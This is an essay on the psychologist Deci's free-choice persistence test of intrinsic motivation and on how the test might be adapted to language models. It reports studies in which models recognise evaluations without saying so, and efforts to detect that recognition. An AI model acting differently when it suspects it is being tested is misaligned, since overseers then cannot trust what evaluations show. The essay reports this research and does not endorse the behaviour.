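# Free-choice persistence as a test of intrinsic motivation in language models

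## What is the free-choice test, and what is it meant to detect?

The free-choice test is a procedure from experimental psychology for measuring intrinsic motivation, which means doing an activity for the interest or satisfaction it provides, with no separate reward. An experimenter gives a person a target activity, such as a set of puzzles, then ends the instructions and any payment, leaves the room on a pretext, and secretly times how long the person keeps at it. During this free-choice period, the person may continue, do something else or do nothing. The share of the period spent on the target activity is the person's free-choice persistence. Psychologists have used the test on students, schoolchildren and toddlers for more than fifty years, and it is now a candidate for use on language models, the programs behind chat assistants. A model can produce fluent text saying it enjoys its work,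 whatever caused it to produce that text, so measuring its behaviour might work better than relying on what it says.

The social psychologist Edward Deci introduced the test in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). He considered a person intrinsically motivated to do an activity when they get "no apparent rewards except the activity itself". This definition applies whether the motivation is innate or learned.

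Extrinsic motivation is acting for the sake of something separable from the activity, such as money or a grade. The same behaviour can be extrinsically or intrinsically motivated. *Beyond Reinforcement*, by Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, gives the example of reading a book, which one person does for a reward and another because the content is interesting. People can also adopt an outside goal as their own and pursue it freely. The teaching guide *How to deal with the unmotivated medical student in small group sessions?* points out that their motivation is still extrinsic, because the activity serves an outcome apart from itself. For example, a student who revises anatomy alone to become a good doctor is persisting without pay or supervision, but may find anatomy dull.

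Besides timing people, experimenters ask them why they do something, usually with rating scales, but the answers may not reflect their motives. Participants may want to please the experimenter, or may not know their own motives. Luyten and Lens (1981), in *The Effect of Earlier Experience and Reward Contingencies on Intrinsic Motivation*, describe an account on which people infer their own motives much as an onlooker would, by checking whether a conspicuous reward could explain what they did. If that is right, a rating of interest is partly a guess from circumstances. When Luyten and Lens gave 40 students at Leuven both a timed free period and a questionnaire, the two measures hardly correlated. Timing also works with subjects who cannot fill in a questionnaire, and psychologists have used a version of this test to study how readily toddlers of about 20 months help adults.

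Researchers in 1971 had another reason to want a behavioural measure. Behaviourism, the school that explained behaviour by external rewards and punishments, still dominated American psychology, and many of its members were suspicious of the idea that an inner force could cause behaviour. A time measured with a stopwatch was harder for them to dismiss.

### Deci's first experiment

Deci wanted to know what happens to people's interest in an activity after they are paid for it and the payment stops. Operant psychology, the branch of behaviourism concerned with reinforcement, predicted that the behaviour would increase during payment and then return to its starting level. Deci expected it to fall below that level. He drew on Richard de Charms, who had argued that part of the satisfaction in an activity comes from being the origin of one's own actions. A person who starts a puzzle out of curiosity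 and is then paid for it may come to see the money as the reason for doing it, and so have no reason to continue when the payment stops.

The participants were 24 students in two groups. Each came for three sessions, at least a day apart, to work on the Soma puzzle, a set of seven three-dimensional pieces that the solver fits together to match a drawing. According to Zviran's *Monetary Reward Damages Intrinsic Drive*, a consultancy's summary of the experiment, copies of *Time*, *The New Yorker* and *Playboy* lay on the table. After a few puzzles, the experimenter told the participant to do whatever he or she liked and left for eight minutes, on the pretext of feeding results to a computer and fetching another drawing. During that time, the experimenter watched through a one-way window and recorded how many seconds the participant worked on the puzzle.

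The groups differed only in session two, when the experimenter offered one group a dollar for every puzzle solved. In session three, he told that group there was no money to pay them again. Neither group then had reason to expect a reward, so any difference between them had to come from what happened in session two or from chance.

Zviran gives the results in rounded minutes of puzzle play out of the eight:

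| Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in session 2 | 3.5–4 (no pay) | about 5 ($1 per puzzle) | 2.5–3 (no pay) |
| Never paid | 3.5–4 | 3.5–4 | the same or slightly more |

These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution. Ryan and colleagues describe the unpaid group differently, saying its puzzle time also fell between the first and last sessions, but by less. In both accounts, the paid group's puzzle time fell more than the unpaid group's, and Deci's hypothesis was about the direction of this difference.

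Psychologists use the term "undermining effect" when free-choice persistence is lower after an expected reward has come and gone than it would have been with no offer at all. The experiment is weak evidence for this effect. Ryan and colleagues call the result only marginally significant, and Luyten and Lens call it nonsignificant. The two descriptions mean much the same thing, since a marginal result narrowly misses the conventional threshold for ruling out chance. With 24 people in two groups, a few unusually keen or bored participants could shift the averages considerably. Even Richard Ryan, who went on to build a theory of motivation with Deci, writes with his colleagues that a paper with such small samples and shaky findings would very likely not get published today. They think it lasted because of its method. Critics took up that method within a few years, including Calder (1975) in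 *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*.

Deci first placed the free-choice period in the middle of each session, with more puzzles to follow. This was a weakness because participants may have felt that they still had to perform, and practising during the break could have helped them with the next drawing. In experiments published in 1972, he used a single session with the free-choice period at the end and compared randomly assigned groups. The undermining effect was much clearer in these experiments, but researchers argued for decades before settling how far it holds across tasks and rewards.

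### The conditions that make persistence informative

A person who keeps solving puzzles when left alone in a room might do so for many reasons, and the free-choice test tries to rule out as many as possible of those other than intrinsic motivation. Ryan and colleagues list five conditions, each of which excludes a different explanation: the participants are alone, nobody is observing them as far as they know, they are free to choose what to do, they have alternatives at hand, and they have no explicit incentive to continue the target activity.

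Leaving participants alone removes social reasons to continue, such as the feeling that it would be rude to put the puzzle down in front of the experimenter. They also need to believe that they are unobserved, because people can perform for an absent audience if they think it will learn what they did. Experimenters call cues that suggest what they hope to see demand characteristics, and a suspected hidden window is a strong one. Deci's participants were in fact under observation for the whole eight minutes, and the test depended on their not knowing it.

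The pretext therefore needs care. Luyten and Lens told their students, who were copying printed models with wooden cubes, that a computer would analyse their first series of models to select the next, and that the experimenter had to go to a terminal in an adjoining room. The story was meant to convince students that the experimenter would neither find out nor care what they did in the meantime. But like Deci's pretext, it gave students some reason to practise, because it led them to expect a second series.

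The experimenter must tell participants explicitly that they are free to choose what to do. If the last thing they heard was "please solve these", they may carry on only because they are still following that instruction. Deci's experimenter told participants, before leaving the room, that they could do as they liked.

What a participant gives up by continuing depends on the alternatives. If a room contains nothing but puzzles, a long stretch of puzzle play mainly shows that people dislike boredom. Luyten and Lens put popular magazines directly in front of each student to provide a real alternative. A later experiment, in *Diminished neural responses predict enhanced intrinsic motivation and sensitivity to external incentive*, moved the choice onto a computer screen. After nine minutes of word problems, participants had five minutes in which they could do more problems, read an archived news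 site, or clear the screen and wait for the experimenter, switching among the three as often as they liked. The measure was the percentage of this time spent on word problems. An advantage of this version is that it explicitly offers doing nothing as an option, whereas participants in Deci's room had to think of it themselves.

The absence of incentives is the condition that a careless design breaks most easily, because people can keep expecting payment after it stops. To guard against this, Luyten and Lens paid students for each of three models, announced that the money had run out, and then had them build a fourth model for nothing before the free period began. Deci's second session shows what happens without such a precaution. The paid group's puzzle time in the break rose to about five minutes while the dollar was still on offer, but practice could help them earn money that day, so the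 increase doesn't show greater interest.

### Two uses of the measure

Researchers draw two different quantities from the same stopwatch, and they support different conclusions.

One measure is the level of persistence, the share of the free-choice period that a participant spends on the activity. Someone who spends four of eight minutes on the puzzle has a persistence of 50 per cent. This figure is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how good the magazines are, how long the period lasts and how tired the participant is. It is more informative when compared with another level measured in the same way, such as the same person's persistence at a different activity. Even then, its reliability depends on how well the five conditions are met. For example, the measure can't distinguish participants who carried on because they felt they ought to from those who were enjoying themselves.

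The other quantity is the difference that a reward leaves behind. Write P₁ and P₃ for the paid group's average time in the first and third sessions, and U₁ and U₃ for the unpaid group's. Deci's measure was

D = (P₃ − P₁) − (U₃ − U₁),

the change in the paid group less the change in the unpaid group. With the midpoints of Zviran's ranges, the paid group goes from 3.75 minutes to 2.75, a change of −1, and the unpaid group's change is about zero or slightly positive, so D is about a minute in the negative direction or a little more. (If the unpaid group also declined, as Ryan and colleagues have it, D is smaller than the paid group's own drop.) In the single-session design there is no earlier period to subtract, and D is simply the rewarded group's average less the unrewarded group's.

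The subtraction largely cancels the effects of the magazines, the room and the tedium of a third visit, because these affect both groups alike. It also makes the two accounts testable, since D should be around zero once the effect of the payment has worn off if the operant account is right, and negative if Deci's is.

But D measures something narrower than the level does. A negative D is evidence that the history of reward changed something that had been keeping people at the activity, but it does not measure how interested they originally were. A D of zero is even harder to interpret, because it can mean either that the reward did no harm or that there was no interest for it to harm. The review *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* notes that the early studies dealt with this by choosing tasks at which participants already persisted, and that a well-known study of drawing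 in nursery schools took only the half or so of the children who had shown the most interest at the start. The second use therefore depends on the first, because somebody has to establish that people are interested in the activity before an experiment can test whether payment weakens that interest.

D can also be positive, or larger for one kind of reward than another. In the third experiment of the 1971 paper, Deci kept nearly the same design but replaced the dollars with praise. Persistence declined over the sessions in the unpraised group but not in the praised group. He proposed that praise adds to people's sense of competence without making them feel bought.

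The free-choice test is different from the "free-choice paradigm" used in research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. In that procedure, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate several items, choose between two that they rated alike, and then rate the items again. Some papers on language models with "free choice" in the title come from that research and have no bearing on persistence.

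### Facts about language models that the test depends on

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given tokens x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, it computes the probability P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. When this loop ends, the model computes nothing until a program calls it again.

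In a chat, special markers divide the text into turns that alternate between the user and the model. The model's turn normally ends when it produces an end-of-turn token, which has a probability at every step, just as ordinary words do. The program then stops generating and returns control to the user. The model therefore stops by producing a particular token, and a longer reply is one in which that token came later. A model can't sit idle for eight minutes as a person can, which makes the experimenter's exit from the room hard to reproduce.

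The system prompt and the harness also shape what the model produces. The system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation, usually with instructions about the model's role and the task. The harness is the program that sends the model prompts, runs its tools and calls it again. If a model writes code in an automated setting, for example, the harness runs the code, adds the output to the text and starts another turn, often until the task is complete or the session reaches a turn limit. The harness can start a new turn even after the model produces an end-of-turn token, so the length of a session may depend as much on the harness as on the model.

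A model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, ordinarily stay the same throughout a conversation, so an earlier turn can affect a later one only through the text that the harness includes in the model's input. A participant in Deci's experiment remembered the dollar from one session to the next, but a model in a new conversation has no information from the previous one unless the harness supplies it.

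The weights are set in two broad stages of training. First, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant with a consistent style and habits. It does this partly by having the model imitate examples of good replies and partly by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure gives each of the model's replies a number and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. The resulting habits can include finishing a task once started or closing with an offer of further help.

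The word "reward" therefore has two meanings for a model, and confusing them would spoil any attempt to copy Deci's design. A training reward is the numerical signal that changed the model's weights during reinforcement learning. It is ordinarily not used after training, though its effects remain in the weights. A promised reward is described only in the prompt, such as a $200 tip that the model will never receive, and it does not change the weights. Deci both announced his dollar reward and paid it to the same student within an hour. A promised reward reproduces the announcement without the payment, while a training reward changes later behaviour, as payment can, but typically without any announcement that the model could read.

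## How well does persistence measure intrinsic motivation in people?

Deci's 1971 experiment was too small to settle whether payment weakens interest, so the case for this undermining effect depends on later experiments. Those experiments are also the main evidence that the free-choice test works. If people persist less after treatment that should dull their interest, and more after treatment that should increase it, then persistence probably measures something close to interest. But people also persist because they have failed at something and want to prove themselves, or because they dislike leaving a job unfinished, and they sometimes stop only because they want a rest.

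### The size of the undermining effect

When Deci moved to a single session in 1972, he gave up the first-session baseline and relied on random assignment. With enough participants, the groups should start out about equally interested, so a gap between them in the free-choice period is evidence that the reward had an effect. However, the experimenter doesn't learn how interested any one person was beforehand.

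The 1973 field experiment on drawing in nursery schools kept the baseline but moved the test from the laboratory to the classroom. It included only children who already liked to draw. Observers first recorded how much of their free play the children spent with felt-tip markers in their own classroom. An experimenter then took 51 of them, one at a time, to another room to draw. Some had agreed to draw to win a "Good Player" certificate with a gold star and a ribbon. Others received the certificate as a surprise at the end, and the rest neither expected nor received an award. One to two weeks later, the markers were back in the classroom, nobody mentioned awards, and the observers timed the children's drawing again.

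The children who had drawn to earn the certificate now spent about 8.6 per cent of their free play drawing, compared with 16.7 per cent for those who received nothing and 18.1 per cent for those who received one as a surprise. The surprise group had done the same drawing and received the same certificate, so neither can account for the drop. Only the first group had drawn in order to get something.

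By 1999 there were enough experiments of this kind to pool. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, combined the results of 128 studies. The experiments had used different activities and free-choice periods of different lengths, so the analysis expressed each result on a common scale,

d = (M_R − M_C) / s,

where M_R is the rewarded group's average persistence, M_C is the comparison group's, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals are spread around their group's average. A d of −0.40 means that the rewarded group fell short by four tenths of that spread. If s were 150 seconds, the shortfall would be one minute out of Deci's eight. Assuming that times in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, an unrewarded person picked at random would outlast a rewarded one about 61 times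 in 100, where no effect at all would give 50.

The analysis sorted rewards by what a person had to do to earn them:

| What the person received | Free-choice persistence (d) | Self-reported interest (d) |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for doing the activity at all ("engagement-contingent") | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| A reward for finishing it ("completion-contingent") | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| A reward for doing it well ("performance-contingent") | −0.28 | no reliable change |
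| Positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.31 |

The nursery-school certificate is an example of the first row, and Deci's dollar per puzzle is an example of the second. The effects are real but modest, and the groups overlap so much that a researcher couldn't tell with much confidence from one person's persistence whether that person had earlier received a reward.

Rewards reduced persistence more than they reduced reported interest. In the first two rows, persistence fell by more than twice as much as reported interest, and in the third it fell while reported interest stayed about the same. Rating scales may be less sensitive than persistence, but that alone would not easily explain the gap, because positive feedback affected reported interest almost as much as it affected persistence. Rewards may also affect persistence through something other than interest.

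The averages are also limited because, as Vansteenkiste and Deci (2003) point out in *Competitively Contingent Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, every participant who could earn a reward in the roughly 100 experiments on tangible rewards got one. Researchers arranged this on purpose, since missing out on a reward can itself reduce motivation by making people feel incompetent. The one exception they found was a 1977 experiment in which members of a group competed for money. Average persistence fell very sharply in that experiment, but the published data combined winners and losers.

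### Why a reward might reduce persistence

Deci and Ryan explain the effect with cognitive evaluation theory. In this theory, people need to feel autonomous (the source of their own actions) and competent (able to do things well), and activities interest them partly by meeting those needs. A reward that people have to work for gives control of the activity to whoever offers the reward, so people feel less autonomous. It may also be a sign of success, which makes them feel more competent. Their interest falls or rises depending on which change is larger. This fits the order of the rows in the table: a reward for merely taking part gives no sign of competence and does the most harm, while praise is a sign of competence and involves little control.

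Experiments on competition also support the theory, and their main comparisons don't rely on payment. Vansteenkiste and Deci describe a 1981 experiment in which participants solved puzzles beside the experimenter's accomplice, who always finished more slowly. Some participants were told to beat the other person, and the others only to work as fast as they could. Both groups could see that they had done better, but those told to compete spent less time on the puzzles afterwards. In a later experiment by Reeve and Deci (1996), winners persisted less if the experimenter had pressured them to win. Competence was about the same in each comparison, so the difference probably came from feeling controlled.

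The main alternative is the overjustification hypothesis, for which *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Post-Reward Task Engagement* (Goswami, 2016) cites David Greene and Mark Lepper. It builds on the idea that people infer their own motives much as an onlooker would. A child who enjoys drawing and is also drawing for a certificate has two reasons to draw, either of which would be enough. The certificate is the more obvious reason, so she attributes her drawing to it and concludes that she must not like drawing very much. So when she later has the chance to draw without a certificate on offer, she plays with something else. Proponents predict this effect only when people found the activity interesting to begin with, the activity was obviously a means to the reward, and people no longer expect a reward.

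The nursery-school result fits both explanations, because a surprise certificate neither controls the drawing nor supplies a reason for it, so both predict that it does no harm. The gap between the columns of the table is more helpful. If people persist less because they have concluded that they are not very interested, their ratings of interest should fall at least as clearly as their behaviour, but on average the ratings fell less. Vansteenkiste and Deci use cognitive evaluation theory to explain this. They suggest that people enjoy a reward for good performance because it confirms their ability, and so rate the activity highly, but also feel controlled by the reward and are less likely to take up the activity unprompted. This is plausible, but if it is right, people's enjoyment of an activity can change separately from their readiness to start it unasked, and the free-choice test measures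 only their readiness.

### The behaviourists' objection

The behaviourist psychologists Judy Cameron, David Pierce and Robert Eisenberger argued in the 1990s that the undermining effect was narrow and easy to avoid. In a 1994 meta-analysis, Cameron and Pierce found no general loss of intrinsic motivation from rewards, and a negative effect on persistence only where people expected a tangible reward for simply doing the task. The question mattered in practice because schools and hospital wards were running token economies, in which people earn tokens for good conduct and exchange them for things they want. If rewards usually destroy interest, such schemes could leave people worse off once the tokens stop.

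Deci, Koestner and Ryan wrote their 1999 analysis largely as a reply to earlier ones. They objected that the earlier averages included dull tasks, in which people have little interest to lose, and that this pulled the averages towards zero. They also objected that the general averages combined different kinds of reward. In the table, completion-contingent payment has an effect of −0.36 and praise has an effect of +0.33, so an equal mixture of the two would average almost zero.

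I think the reply shows that the effect isn't limited to a few experiments, but the behaviourists were right that it depends heavily on how people receive the reward.

In a later pair of puzzle experiments, participants who earned rewards in a setting that emphasised their freedom persisted longer than unrewarded participants and felt more self-determined. Cognitive evaluation theory can explain this, since the rewards evidently did not feel controlling. But it means that nobody can predict from the reward alone whether persistence will rise or fall. "Uses and Abuses of Meta-Analysis", a commentary on the 1999 analysis, warned against relying on averages when results depend so much on combinations of conditions.

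Both camps measured intrinsic motivation largely by free-choice time. They disagreed about when rewards reduce it, but resolving that disagreement would not show whether free-choice time reflects interest.

### Persistence without enjoyment

An experimenter can end a payment by announcing that the money has run out, but Vansteenkiste and Deci point out that there is no such way to end a person's need to prove their worth. If an experiment has led someone to feel that their value depends on doing well at a puzzle, they will still feel that way during the free-choice period. They may then keep working, tense and determined, without being interested in the puzzle. This ego-involved persistence can satisfy every condition of the free-choice test.

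Ryan, Koestner and Deci tested how ego involvement affects persistence in three experiments published in 1991. They compared ego-involved participants, who had come to see the task as a measure of their worth, with task-involved participants, who had not. In the first experiment, both groups were told they had done well, and the ego-involved participants then persisted less than the task-involved ones. In the second, the feedback did not confirm that they had done well, and the ego-involved participants persisted more. The third experiment compared positive feedback with no feedback. Ego-involved participants again tended to persist less than task-involved participants after positive feedback, and they tended to persist more when they received no feedback.

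The reversal makes sense if these people wanted reassurance. Someone trying to prove their ability can put the puzzle down after hearing that they did well, but still has something to prove if they hear otherwise or hear nothing. A researcher who measured only time spent on the puzzle would have wrongly concluded from the second experiment that people find a task more interesting when their self-worth is at stake and the feedback disappoints them.

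But the ego-involved participants did not report the interest, enjoyment and sense of choice that normally accompany intrinsic motivation, whereas the task-involved participants did. Persistence correlated positively with reported interest in the conditions where the researchers expected intrinsic motivation, but not in those where they expected ego-involved persistence. The researchers therefore proposed using both measures together, and treating persistence as intrinsically motivated only when it correlates positively with reported interest.

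This check is useful, but it depends on what people say about their motives, and researchers began timing persistence partly because they distrusted such reports. A correlation also describes a group, so it can't show whether a particular participant was enjoying the puzzle or trying to repair their pride. The near-zero correlation that Luyten and Lens found is a warning sign, but it may be noise, because a sample as small as theirs could easily miss a moderate correlation.

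Reeve and Deci tried to separate the two motives by behaviour alone. They divided free-choice time into time spent on new puzzles and time spent on puzzles participants had already seen. They reasoned that an interested person looks for novelty and challenge, while a person who has done badly returns to the puzzles that went wrong. Vansteenkiste and Deci used this division with 80 students at the University of Rochester, most of whom competed for $3 against a fictitious opponent, supposedly in the next room. The experimenter decided in advance who would win and announced the result of each puzzle over an intercom. For the free-choice period, two unused puzzles and some popular magazines were at the other end of the table.

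Students who lost the competition spent more time on the old puzzles than those who won or never competed, as the ego-involvement account predicts. Winners showed more intrinsic motivation than losers. Telling some losers that they had done better than 70 per cent of earlier participants raised their intrinsic motivation above that of losers who were not told this. A further group was told the same thing and was also paid $3 for reaching that standard. They showed less intrinsic motivation in their behaviour than the losers who received only the feedback, but reported just as much enjoyment. Feeling competent statistically accounted for the differences in enjoyment but not for those in behaviour.

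Dividing the time in this way gives each participant a separate score for each motive, which the correlation can't provide. It assumes that interest leads people towards new puzzles. Some people return to an old puzzle because they are curious about how it works, and the division would count their curiosity as wounded pride. Comparing groups reduces this problem, since such people should appear among both winners and losers.

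### Wanting to finish

People also carry on with things because they have started them. In a series of experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, participants partway through a boring task could quit or complete it for the same pay. About half continued, even though they could have used the time to earn money elsewhere. In the first two studies, they lost an average of 55 and 35 cents in potential earnings, a noticeable sum for this kind of work.

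When the researchers asked why, participants gave various reasons that amounted to wanting to persist or to complete the task for its own sake. Further studies ruled out the obvious alternatives, that participants enjoyed the task or expected something extra for finishing. The choice also varied with whether the researchers presented it as a test of persistence or of decision-making, and with how persistent the participant generally was.

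These people had no separate reward for continuing and were not interested in the activity, yet their behaviour would have counted as free-choice persistence if someone had timed it. The wording result suggests that some of them were responding to demand characteristics, since calling something a persistence test strongly hints that good performance means persisting. A general disposition to persist is harder to remove through study design, because people bring it with them. Random assignment spreads such people evenly across groups, which protects a comparison between a rewarded and an unrewarded group. But it doesn't help to interpret the level of persistence itself, for example to show that someone who spent six of eight minutes on a puzzle must have liked it.

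An experimenter can at least avoid interrupting people mid-task. If the free-choice period begins when a participant is two pieces short of solving a puzzle, the next minute mostly measures the wish to finish it. The experimenter can also compare persistence at an interesting task with persistence at an equally unfinished dull one. Someone who finishes everything they start will spend about as long on each, so only extra time on the interesting task is evidence of interest.

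A break in the middle of an experiment, like the one Deci first used, creates a similar difficulty, because people may treat it as part of the job. Vansteenkiste and Deci therefore describe a measure in which participants assume that nobody will know what they do and that nobody will ask them to work on the activity again. The second assumption matters because people who expect another round may use the break to prepare for it, even when they are alone and unobserved.

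### When to measure, and for how long

Benjamin Wiechman and Suzanne Gurland pointed out in 2009 that the length of the free-choice period is arbitrary. Experimenters have used five, eight and ten minutes, among other lengths. No theory of intrinsic motivation determines which length is right, and the choice can change the result.

The length of the free-choice period can change which of two people appears more persistent. Suppose one person works on the puzzles for four minutes and then reads a magazine, while another reads for four minutes and then works on the puzzles until the period ends. If the period lasts four minutes, the first person's persistence is 100 per cent and the second's is zero. If it lasts eight, both are at 50 per cent. If it lasts twelve, the first is at 33 per cent and the second at 67. Recording when people start and stop would show this difference in timing, which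 a single total leaves out.

How long researchers wait to measure behaviour after the reward ends matters for the same reason. Goswami argued that the laboratory experiments on adults had measured behaviour only immediately after the reward ended, and that researchers had then generalised from this to lasting effects. He had participants choose 30 times in a row between a maths problem and a short video. The first eight choices were unpaid. During the next ten, one group earned a small bonus, typically five cents, each time they chose maths. Before the last twelve, that group learned how much it had earned, and the bonus stopped.

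In the last twelve trials, the paid group chose maths less often than the unpaid group at first, but then recovered. If the reward had damaged their interest, they should have chosen maths less often throughout. In the journal version, *The dynamic effect of incentives on postreward task engagement* (2017), Goswami and Oleg Urminsky reported that engagement returned to its starting level or higher. When the paid trials are included, the bonus led people to do considerably more maths overall.

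Goswami and Urminsky explain the dip as a break. People try to balance effort and leisure, and a bonus tempts them to put in more effort than usual, so when it ends they feel entitled to watch some videos. If this is right, the dip should be smaller when the task is easier, because there is less effort to make up for, and when the bonus is larger, because the money already compensates people for their effort. Both predictions held. The older theories have trouble explaining the result for larger bonuses, since a larger reward should feel more controlling and give people a more convincing explanation of their own behaviour. The dip also appeared among participants who had shown little interest in maths at the start, and a loss of intrinsic motivation is unlikely to explain it because they had little to lose.

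How far this undercuts the earlier experiments depends on how similar the situations are. Goswami's paid participants had usually done more maths than the unpaid ones by the time the bonus stopped, so they had more reason to want a rest. In Deci's design the paid and unpaid groups both worked through puzzles, which should leave a smaller difference in tiredness. Goswami's participants also chose between maths and a video, which is closer to choosing between work and leisure than between two pastimes. Goswami cites field studies in which temporary incentives had no harmful after-effects, including one on giving up smoking and one on school performance, but interest in the activity itself is rarely why people give up smoking.

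The nursery-school experiment, with its gap of one to two weeks, is still the best evidence that a drop can outlast any need for a rest. Ryan and colleagues describe a field experiment at a college newspaper in 1971, in which Deci took measurements over a longer period. Two teams wrote headlines, and for three weeks one team earned 50 cents per headline. After the payments stopped, an experimenter whom both teams took for a supervisor secretly timed their work for another three weeks, and then for two weeks of the following semester. The unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team improved little. This is weak evidence because each team had only four people. Speed is also a doubtful sign of interest, since a writer who enjoys headlines may choose to spend longer on them.

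If researchers measure persistence only in the first few minutes after a reward ends, a drop could mean that people have lost interest or that they want a break. Measuring again after people have rested can separate these explanations, because the drop should remain only if they have lost interest.

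## What would it mean for the experimenter to leave a language model?

Deci could leave his participants alone because they would go on doing something without him, even if they only sat still. A language model does nothing between calls, and each call must give it some text to continue. Anyone running the test on a model must therefore decide what text it receives once the task is over, and the model may take that text as a hint about what to do next. The five conditions that Ryan and colleagues list for the human test help show which hints matter.

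### The five conditions, one by one

For a model, being alone would mean having no user turn to answer. Post-training teaches chat models to reply to users, so a new user message gives a model a reason to keep going, much as an experimenter sitting across the table does for a student. Earlier messages also matter, because the model's input still contains the words "please solve these" in full at every later step, whereas a student may half forget them once the experimenter has left. If the experimenter deleted the whole history, the model would have no record of the activity, and its next move would be a fresh choice rather than persistence. It makes more sense to keep the history and add a clear statement that the instruction no longer applies.

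The experimenter has to record the session, as Deci secretly did, so the equivalent of being unobserved is a session that the model doesn't treat as a test. This is hard to arrange because recent models often recognise tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two of Anthropic's Claude models. When the institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5 per cent. But the rate at which they mentioned being evaluated without being asked fell from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.6. An experimenter who only searched transcripts for such remarks would have wrongly concluded that the newer model was worse at recognising tests. Anthropic has since released further models, whose rates may differ.

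Asking the model afterwards whether it recognized the test isn't a perfect check either, because the question may prompt the answer. Donnelly and colleagues therefore looked for evidence of recognition inside a model. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be an evaluation. They tried three families of methods for predicting the § from the model's internal activity, but none worked reliably. For now, an experimenter can make recognition less likely but can't confirm that it didn't happen.

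The choice of target activity affects the risk. On three sets of exam-style questions, the original Qwen model's reasoning included remarks about facing a test question in 34.5 to 44.5 per cent of cases. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, the figure was 7.5 per cent. Deci's puzzles are more like the exam questions because each has a correct solution, so an open-ended activity may be safer.

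It is less clear how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. In one study, a model's explicit remarks about being tested had little causal effect on its benchmark behaviour, while in another they made a model refuse more requests. Neither result concerns persistence. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue that recognition threatened their own experiments on task choice less than it threatens most evaluations, because the "right" choice was far from obvious. This is less reassuring for a free-choice test. A model might carry on if it treats the session as a test of diligence, or stop as soon as it can if it treats it as a test of following instructions, so the experimenter wouldn't know the direction of the bias.

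Free choice requires explicitly releasing the model from the task, and the system prompt must not contradict that release. A message can tell a model that it may do as it likes while its system prompt still describes it as a puzzle-solving assistant. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) let three Claude models explore four virtual rooms and read the letters in them. They told each model "you are an AI agent reading letters", which isn't an order to read but implies that an agent in that role would read.

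The alternatives have to be activities the model can actually do. In a plain chat, the only alternative to writing puzzles is writing something else. Wang and colleagues instead gave each of 20 models an isolated virtual computer with a command line, web search and a tool for opening web pages, which is closer to a table with magazines on it. Even so, weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B often got confused by the tools and quit early. If such a model returned to its puzzles, it might be because puzzles need no tools.

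For a language model, the equivalent of doing nothing is a stop option, an explicit way to end the session with no stated penalty. Without one, the experimenter may not be able to tell what the end of a session means. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveys 17 widely used frameworks for building agents, models that act through tools. In some, including OpenAI's Agents SDK, a session ends when the model produces text without calling a tool. In others, it ends when the model makes a dedicated completion call, and often a cap on turns ends the session if nothing else does. If a model wrote a poem after its release, OpenAI's rule would end the session there, even though the model might have gone on to do something else.

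A stop option also combines two decisions, leaving the activity and leaving the experiment. *What can we learn from free exploration lab experiments?*, an informal research note, distinguishes them. A student who puts down the puzzle and stares out of the window has left only the activity. A model can do the same if the harness offers a way to wait, as Tagliabue and Dung's did. One of their models, Claude Opus 4, spent a large share of its sessions pausing between letters, but it filled the pauses with written reflections. A scorer would have to decide whether these pauses count as doing nothing.

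The last condition, the absence of incentives, can only be partly met. The experimenter can easily leave out promised rewards, but a model released from the task may still tend to continue because of rewards it received in training.

### Four ways to stage the departure

The closest copy of Deci's parting words is a message telling the model that the task is over and it may do as it likes. Wang and colleagues used a similar message, though no task came before it. It began "You have some free time. Do whatever you'd like". They also told the model it could signal when it was done and offered it "any topic, any style, any length", a phrase that suits writing better than browsing or stopping. Such a message makes the freedom explicit, but it is still a user turn, and the model has been trained to answer those. It also covers only one turn, after which the harness must either end the session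 or supply more text.

Automatic turns are one way to supply more text. If each turn contains the word "continue", the experimenter is ordering the persistence that the test is supposed to measure. An empty turn gives no such order, but the input still contains the markers for a user's turn, so the model still has a user to answer.

Longer automatic turns can also influence behaviour without giving an order. Tagliabue and Dung's program sent the model its recent history and a list of possible actions at every call, and prompted it for a diary entry every 30 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4 often got stuck repeating the same few actions. Tagliabue and Dung suspect that their set-up caused this, because the history eventually stopped showing how many letters there were, while "read a letter" stayed on the list. If so, a routine menu can keep a model trying an activity after there is nothing left of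 it to do.

The harness can instead feed the model its own output. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran agents this way with no assigned task, returning each response to the model as a private note at the start of its next cycle. A human operator replied only when the agent sent a message. This removes the user turn, but more of the instruction then comes from the system prompt. In that prompt, Szeider told the agents that they could do what they wanted, but also that they were "designed for continuous exploration" and "must proactively choose what to explore". An agent that did nothing would have disobeyed its instructions, and every run lasted ten cycles whatever the agent did.

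Szeider's harness also used a template to prompt the model for a reflection and a plan, then passed them to the next cycle. If a model plans to write another puzzle and then does so, its persistence may come from following the plan. An experimenter can drop the template, but a model may still write plans unprompted.

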